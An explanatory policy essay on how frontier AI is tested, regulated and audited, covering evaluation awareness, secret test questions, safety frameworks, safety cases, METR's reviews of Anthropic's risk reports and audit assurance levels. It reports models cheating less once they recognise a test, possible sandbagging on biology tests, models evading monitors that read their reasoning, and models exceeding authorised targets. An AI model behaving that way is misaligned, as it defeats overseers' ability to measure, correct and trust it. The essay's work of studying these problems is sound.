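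The third method is an experiment that changes only what the model believes about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the experimenter added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This comparison is tentative because it used a single task and the work took a couple of days. It is still more useful than a count of suspicious remarks, because it measures how much the belief changes the behaviour.

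A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a model recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$r_{\text{test}}=a\,r_{\text{aware}}+(1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose the model recognises 80% of the tests and cheats at the rates for Fable 5.2, which are 7% when it recognises a test and 34% when it does not. The tester will measure a cheating rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or about 12%. If the model treats real use as real, it will cheat 34% of the time. Repeating the test with thousands more questions would make the 12% more precise but would not bring it closer to 34%.

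Such results are hard to interpret, as tests of OpenAI's recent models show. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. According to the online publication Transformer, Apollo ran its own tests on Astra and concluded that, because of the model's higher awareness, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

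GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but scored about the same on most alignment tests, according to the system card highlights reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads the similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. The worry is reasonable, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

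A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz mentioned sandbagging as a concern. He offered no direct evidence of it, and small declines have many ordinary causes. But as long as testers can't rule it out, a low score on the virology quiz is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

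### Secret questions and realistic tasks

Testers can keep the questions secret and replace them regularly to limit the damage if some leak. Secrecy is hard to maintain when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer receives every question during the test and could keep a copy. The tester then needs an enforceable agreement with the developer or a separate machine to run the model on.

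New questions also have to be as difficult as the old ones. If this year's set lowers scores by 3 percentage points, a model that would have scored 96% last year gets 93% and falls below a 95% pass mark. Examiners can correct for this by putting some of the same questions in both sets, but those questions then have to stay secret for longer.

A model can recognise the style of a test even if the questions are secret. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from the training data, so that the developer still knows how the tests work but the model knows less. Cam acknowledges that the proposal so far rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments. A capable model might still recognise a task that looks artificial.

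Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. One way to make them so is to base tests on ordinary work. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Such tests should predict everyday behaviour better than invented dilemmas. They are less helpful for rare disasters, because ordinary work contains few opportunities to cause one, and adding one may make the task look artificial again.

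Monitoring after release avoids much of this problem by measuring what the model does in use. Singh and colleagues point out that a benchmark alone can't support claims about safety in deployment or behaviour outside its protocol. Monitoring can also show whether the earlier test was accurate. If a model broke its instructions in 1% of test runs but does so in 5% of comparable real tasks, the regulator knows the test is too lenient and can correct it before the next model.

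But monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, which is too late for a biological attack. Developers can't monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computers, and reading customers' conversations raises privacy concerns. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning can also miss whatever the model leaves out of it. Monitoring is therefore best for frequent, moderate failures, and it can't replace pre-release tests for the most severe ones.

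### Secrecy and the right to know the rule

Secret tests conflict with the basic legal principle that people should be able to find out what a rule requires before they face a penalty. A developer that fails a secret test can't easily tell whether its model is dangerous or the question was bad. The faults in SWE-bench Verified show that bad questions are a realistic concern. Secrecy also makes a test harder to reproduce, and the European Commission's checklist for standards requires tests to be reproducible.

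Schools deal with a similar conflict by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret until the day of the exam. A regulator could publish the property it wants to measure, the kinds of task, the scoring rules, the pass mark and some sample questions, and keep only the remaining questions secret. Developers would then know what they have to achieve without knowing which answers to train their models to give.

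A fair system also needs appeals. If a model refuses 474 of 500 harmful requests and the pass mark is 95%, the regulator could show the developer the 26 requests the model answered. The developer could then dispute a badly worded request or a judge's mistake, while the other 474 stayed secret. The regulator would have to replace those 26 requests for the retest, since the developer could otherwise train the model to refuse just those.

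Publishing the scoring rules would still help developers somewhat. A regulator could publish the written criteria for a harmful answer but keep the software that applies them secret, as MLCommons does with its jury, and let an independent body check that the software follows the criteria. For weapons tests, the regulator may have to withhold even the sample questions, because an attacker could learn where a bottleneck is from a good question about how to overcome it.

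## Checking documents and safety arguments when no single score will do

For many severe risks, nobody has a test that suits every developer, and even a fair exam with secret questions needs one. California and the EU have therefore tried another approach, in which each developer writes its own policy on severe risks, called a safety framework, that sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Assessors then check whether the developer follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough.

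### What developers must write and report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on their websites and comply with it. Kodama and Chen explain that the framework must cover subjects including risk assessment, work with third parties and the security of model weights. SB 53 sets no capability thresholds, so a developer only has to describe how it defines and assesses the ones it uses. But the promises in its framework are legally binding, and it can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

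Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice write a similar document, called a Safety and Security Framework.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own; AI systems that evade control | The same kinds of weapon; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
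| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased model weights | Name the attackers the company will keep out, including at least non-state groups, insiders and a model that tries to copy itself out |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
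| Further reports | A summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | An update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

California's 15-day reporting deadline covers, for instance, deaths or injuries from loss of control and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and requires more detailed frameworks than California does.

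The Commission's guidelines suggest that companies that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, carry out a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

### Existence, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for biological risk before release, and to add stronger filters if the model scores above 50%. An assessor can ask whether the framework contains this promise, whether the company ran the test and added the filters, and whether the 50% threshold and the filters are enough to prevent serious harm. The assessor can answer only part of each question with a checklist.

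| Question | Two assessors would probably agree on | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Whether the company has published a framework with capability thresholds | Whether a vague sentence counts as a threshold |
| Did the company do what it says? | Whether it ran the promised tests and reported incidents on time | Whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities |
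| Is what it says enough? | Whether every threshold triggers a safeguard | Whether the safeguard would stop a determined attacker, and how much risk is acceptable |

It is easiest to base a compliance metric on whether a document contains the required elements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the policies of 12 companies for nine elements. All 12 described safeguards for released models, but only nine had capability thresholds and only seven covered capability elicitation. If a regulator gave one point per element, six companies would get full marks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates.

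Those six policies differed widely. For biological weapons, OpenAI compared the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind compared it with the help available in a world without generative AI. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that helped novices only as much as existing free models could therefore cross OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not Meta's. All three companies would still get the same point for having a threshold.

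An assessor needs records to check whether a company did what it promised. Useful metrics include the share of promised tests the company completed and the share of incidents it reported on time. These percentages can mislead. A company that ran 19 of 20 promised tests scores 95% even if the missing test was the only one on biological weapons. Companies can also score better by promising less. A developer that runs three of the four tests it promised for the year has broken its framework, even though it ran more tests than a developer that complied by running the only one it promised.

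A company can miss failures in its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. An auditor who only asked staff whether the classifiers were running might have received an honest but wrong answer.

Direct questions can still help. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Specific answers are also easier to disprove later than general assurances. Employees can provide evidence too, and SB 53 protects those who report violations and requires large developers to give staff who work on risk a way to report concerns anonymously within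 the company.

Adequacy is the hardest to check, though a checklist can cover part of it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for the Code's rules on who must manage risk within a company. The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An assessor can confirm that each responsibility has a named person with a budget, but not that this person would stop a profitable release. Audits under EN 18286, the quality management standard for high-risk systems, have the same limit.

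### A short safety case

A safety case makes adequacy easier to examine because the developer has to set out its reasoning. It consists of a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step, and the assumptions the argument depends on. Here is a small invented example for an AI agent that maintains a company's software.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the agent permanently destroys customer data in the next year is below 5% |
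| Argument | Permanent loss requires three failures: the agent tries to delete data, the access controls let it, and the backup doesn't work |
| Evidence | The agent made no attempt in 3,000 test tasks; the controls blocked all 300 simulated deletions; staff restored the data in all 60 drills |
| Assumptions | The agent will do 50,000 tasks in the year; it behaves at work as it does in tests; the three failures are independent |

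By the rule of three, the failure rates could still be as high as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The expected number of permanent losses at those rates is

$$50{,}000\times0.001\times0.01\times0.05=0.025,$$

or a chance of about 2.5%, which supports the claim. But suppose the agent recognises tests and tries to delete data in 1% of real tasks. The expected number rises to 0.25, and the chance of at least one loss to about 22%. If instead the agent can delete the backups as well, the last safeguard disappears and the chance is about 39%.

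None of the test results changed in these two scenarios, so an assessor who only checked that the company had run 3,000 tests, 300 simulations and 60 drills would have missed both problems. It is more useful to question the assumptions, for example by finding out which accounts can delete a backup.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed real examples. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run of the format. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Anthropic now rates this risk as "low", one step up from its previous rating of "very low".

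The section on misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably don't have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the second claim with four narrower ones, each concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

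Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

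The review had limits too. It was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden most of this. The report would have done well on a checklist because it had claims, evidence and a list of limitations. The reviewers even agreed with its conclusion, but they didn't think the argument was strong enough to establish it. They agreed because the model's capabilities were limited, and a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with every more capable model.

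The report's section on the risk that AI could speed up AI research too much got a similar response in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, it added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

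Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Reviews can still improve the next version of a document. METR (2026) found that the text of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research, then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Common headings would also make reviews easier to compare. For example, METR's March review of another Anthropic report separately assessed the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and the company's redactions (METR, 2026).

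*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more concrete evidence before anyone tries to write standards. For example, nobody can check the claim "our monitoring is strong", but if a company published that its monitor caught 70 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, a rival could repeat the experiment.

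### Making frameworks easier to compare

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. The companies' frameworks were more specific about advanced AI, with thresholds and triggers for new tests. But the companies often didn't explain what they meant by risk, why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result related to the severity and likelihood of harm.

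This last omission makes it hard to compare thresholds even within one company. "Significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon" and "automates most cyberattacks" might both trigger the same safeguards, although one could be a hundred times as harmful. Ziosi and colleagues recommend linking every threshold to severity and likelihood, and deciding in advance which results would lead a company to proceed, strengthen its safeguards, withhold the model or stop development. They also want companies to assess the risk that remains after the safeguards.

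ISO reviews these standards only every five years, and they are often abstract and rarely include stress tests by outsiders. ISO 31000 also doesn't explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents. A combined standard would give every developer the same questions to answer, but it wouldn't show whether the answers were good.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, has compared the published policies of eight companies with the Code's measures. It found no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The other five companies had frameworks, but these often lacked detail. Anthropic described its measures as broad outcomes without measurable protocols, OpenAI gave only illustrative examples of safeguards, and xAI's safeguards didn't correspond to its thresholds. Google DeepMind left out concrete security controls because it expected them to change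 substantially.

These notes, on policies from 2025, are more useful than a single grade. A grade would require someone to decide, for instance, whether missing security controls are worse than vague filters. A grade for documents can also differ from a grade for behaviour. xAI's framework described filters only in general terms, but its Grok 4 model had specific filters for biological and chemical weapons. A company with a polished framework and weak filters might get a better grade.

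A more recent proposal, Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), argues that developers often present value judgements as technical methods. In capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. As with cheating, the scoring rule affects the result. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 30 would score 70% under OpenAI's rule, but 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is cautious because it errs towards overestimating a dangerous ability, but another developer could choose differently and get a much lower score.

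Martino Lena's second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though monitoring its reasoning had become harder and less reliable. Better measurement alone wouldn't have settled how much reliability was enough.

Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to keep a public taxonomy of the steps at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would place its decisions in the taxonomy and explain them. The AI Office could then see, for example, that four developers count refusals as successes, and ask a fifth why it doesn't. It already has the powers to follow up. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

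The taxonomy wouldn't show which choice is right, and the majority could be wrong. Companies might also answer with standard phrases from their lawyers. It would still be an improvement, and it would take little work because developers have already made these choices and only need to write them down.

### Language models as compliance assessors

All this produces a lot of text, and paying experts to read it is expensive. By one estimate, a compliance assessment under the AI Act costs €7,500 per system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do some of the reading.

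Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. It wrote 15 for each of eight uses, including credit scoring, hiring and exam supervision. Each excerpt concerned one of the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and robustness. The researchers steered a third towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

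Six people with legal training then rated the excerpts, with three raters for each one. They used a scale from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Ten language models did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median of the three human ones. They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

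where $O_{ij}$ is the share of excerpts that the model rated $i$ and the experts $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Because of the square, a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best) | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
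| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini (worst) | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' on all but seven excerpts. o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts too high and only 2% too low. Weighted kappa penalizes such errors fairly lightly because most of the differences are small. A regulator should treat them more seriously, since a single point can separate "unclear" from "probably compliant". When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its scores became less generous but agreed less with the experts' overall.

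The human ratings were not very consistent. Krippendorff's alpha for the raters was 0.651, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban proposes for exploratory work and well below his minimum of 0.80 for compliance decisions. Two raters with opposite biases caused much of the disagreement, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The best models' higher figures don't show that the models were more reliable than lawyers, because the researchers compared the models with a median, which smooths out individual errors.

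The test also covers only part of an assessor's job. The systems were fictional, so nobody could check whether a company had done what it described. An assessor would normally question staff and ask for more documents. A developer that knew which model would be used to assess its documentation could also rewrite the text until it passed, without changing the system. Marino and colleagues mention this risk and describe their benchmark as a starting point. For now, a language model seems most useful for finding gaps and contradictions for a person to review.

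### Flexibility and the developer's own exam

The main advantage of checking frameworks and safety cases is that they can fit very different systems before a common benchmark exists. Developers can also revise a framework within weeks when a new danger appears, whereas European standards have taken years.

The objection is that developers choose their own tests and the thresholds for passing them, and can change both. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons between its last two risk reports. Such changes can be justified, for instance if the old tests have become too easy for newer models. But a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to relax a threshold more easily than reasons to tighten one.

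Making the promises binding can worsen this problem, because a vague promise is harder to break. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk, and had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of its models. If only the weaker document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic can break its stronger policy without violating the duty to follow its framework.

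Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That defence is reasonable for some revisions, since nobody could have foreseen in 2023 which tests would still be useful in 2026. It is less convincing for changing a promise to stop, because such a promise is supposed to hold even when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

A regulator could keep most of the flexibility and still set parts of the test, such as the baseline for comparison, the attacker and the inference budget. When a developer changes a threshold, the regulator could require it to publish the reason and to report the next model's results against both the old and new thresholds.

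## Who carries out the checks and what they may see

Reporting results against both an old threshold and a new one helps only if the results are true, and an assessor can check only what the developer lets them see. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives novices little help with biological weapons and that its filters would stop most dangerous requests. An assessor with an ordinary customer account can send the model dangerous requests and count the refusals, but this checks only the claim about the filters.

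### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What the assessor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product gives dangerous answers | What the model could do if the filters failed |
| Model without safeguards | How much the model could help an attacker | Whether the developer has a more capable model that it hasn't released |
| Internal records | Whether the developer ran the promised tests and reported the bad results | Whether the records are complete |
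| Staff interviews | How managers made the release decision in practice | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Weights | Whether further training brings out abilities that prompts missed | Whether customers get the same model |

Technical access doesn't replace other kinds of access. An assessor with the model's weights but not the company's records could measure the model's abilities precisely and never learn that managers had overruled the safety team.

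Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct finding about one system can also mislead people about the company. An audit might cover a well-behaved chatbot and miss an internal model with much broader permissions. The company might relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Or it might protect its public interface well but its servers badly, so a thief could copy the weights and run the model without filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

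Developers have good reason to be careful about giving auditors this much access, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or have the weights stolen by a spy. Other industries handle this by having auditors work on the company's premises, or by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. A newer option is a secure enclave, protected hardware on which an auditor can test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

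If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating. Some refusals are legitimate, for instance when privacy law protects a dataset, so Brundage and colleagues also propose quick arbitration.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The costs are loose estimates.

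| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The tests found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
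| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Output probabilities, sample logs, records of computing use and release decisions, interviews across the company | The auditor repeated the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; possibly several million dollars a year | The weights of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
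| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown ways of cheating; hardware that someone altered before delivery |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence, but only from samples. Suppose a company made 1,000 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in ten of them. An auditor who examines 50 decisions at random will miss all ten with a probability of about

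$$\left(1-\frac{50}{1000}\right)^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

Suppose that ten of a company's 1,000 decisions break a rule. If an auditor examines 50 decisions chosen at random, the chance of missing all ten is about 60%. The auditor would have to examine about 260 decisions to bring this chance below 5%. If the company chooses the 50 decisions, it can make sure that the auditor sees none of the ten.

An AAL-3 audit relies partly on compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing in order to detect secret training. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In a year they can perform

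$$10^5\times(4\times10^{14})\times(3.15\times10^{7})\approx1.3\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP},$$

enough for 12 training runs at California's threshold of 10^26. To rule out even one hidden run of that size, the auditor would have to account for more than 92% of the chips' time. AAL-4 assumes that the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

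They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was probably closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, because the reviewers worked only from the company's own document.

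An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could still find that the safeguards are terrible. Companies will be tempted to advertise the level as a grade, so the audit report should state its conclusion next to the level. The conclusion also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after a release or a serious incident, and monitoring the deployed system for changes with software.

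Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing. That is a reason to want a second opinion on how much auditing a regulator should require, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

### Who could do the work

| | Internal audit | Private assessor | Government body | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
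| Competence | Knows the systems best | Often high, but there are few experts | Depends on budget and pay | Can draw on its members' experts |
| Independence | Weak | Depends on the contract and who pays | From companies, but not always from politicians | Weak without public oversight |
| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract allows | By law in the EU, by agreement in the UK and US | Whatever the members agree to |
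| Funding | The company | Usually the company | Taxpayers | Presumably the members |
| Power to act | Can warn managers and the board | Can refuse to endorse a claim | Fines and recalls in the EU | Could expel a member or withhold a certificate |

No column is best in every row, so these arrangements work better together than alone.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor can read the company's messages, talk to any employee and check a safeguard on the day it changes. An outsider is unlikely to be able to do all of this. Internal audit is also the quickest way to fix a problem, because the company doesn't have to negotiate a contract before the audit starts.

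Managers can ignore what the auditor finds. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. A company can reduce this problem by having the auditor report to independent board members instead of the managers whose work is under review. But those board members still have a duty to the company and may not want the public to know about a serious fault.

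Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. It is still useful, partly because an outside auditor will depend on the records internal auditors keep.

### Private assessors and accreditation

Private assessors can specialise. A small organisation might know a lot about biological weapons but nothing about securing a data centre, so one audit may need several assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor coordinate the others and take responsibility for the whole result.

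Developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each assessor and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Sometimes developers don't disclose the assessor's name. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for the most lenient assessor. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a first standard for these assessments, AEF-1, which requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest.

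Accreditation would go further by establishing which assessors are competent and independent enough for which checks. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A similar board for AI could set auditing standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and take away the certificate of an auditor who did it badly. The rules that Brundage and colleagues favour for auditors include:

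- no shares in the audited company for the lead auditor, and disclosure of shares held by anyone else on the team
- a waiting period for people who move between an AI company and an audit firm
- strict separation of auditing from consulting
- no heavy dependence on the fees of a single client

The last rule is hard to apply. In other fields, a client often counts as too important once it pays 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six equally large AI companies would get about 17% of its fees from each, so every client would exceed the limit. To keep a single $1 million audit below 10%, a firm would need total annual fees of more than $10 million. Large accounting firms could manage this easily, but small specialist groups, which currently have much of the expertise, couldn't. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

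### Should companies pay their own assessors?

The case for making companies pay for audits is that they create the risk and can afford to. Taxpayers don't have to fund them, and the supply of auditors can grow with demand. Audit firms also have a reputation to protect, since nobody would value their opinion if they approved everything.

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues accept that a fee shouldn't depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on the result. They add that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Concern for reputation is also weak protection when the public can't see the evidence and a serious failure may take years to appear.

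A funding clearinghouse could break this link. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a neutral body would choose and pay the assessor. For example, if six companies each paid $1.5 million a year, the resulting $9 million would cover a $1 million AAL-2 audit of each company and leave $3 million to repeat part of the work with different auditors. An auditor would gain nothing from the client by being lenient, and might lose future assignments if the second team found something the first had missed.

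The clearinghouse would then have to match assessors to the risk being examined, since a purely random choice might send cybersecurity specialists to examine a biological risk. Companies would also object to giving their weights to an assessor they had not agreed to work with. The clearinghouse could let a company reject an assessor for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but not because a previous report was unfavourable. This seems better than letting the company choose its own assessor. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026.

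### The EU AI Office and Britain's institute

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the government bodies considered here. Since August 2026, under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and, if they are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

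A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, far more than any audit would cost. The developer can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice.

These powers don't guarantee a good test. The AI Office needs people who can bring out a new model's full capabilities, and it has to compete with AI companies to hire them. Appointing outside experts helps, though they come from the same small pool as private auditors and may have worked for the developer they are examining.

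Britain's AI Security Institute has experienced testers and publishes much of its research, but it relies on developers' goodwill for access, so a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse access next time. The institute can still warn the government and the public, which gives developers some reason to fix the problems it finds.

### The American centre

Like the British institute, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lacks legal power, and it has much less money. Its $10 million a year would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, if it spent the money on nothing else.

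The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). As of November, the head of the centre's parent institute was also the centre's acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems.

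The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

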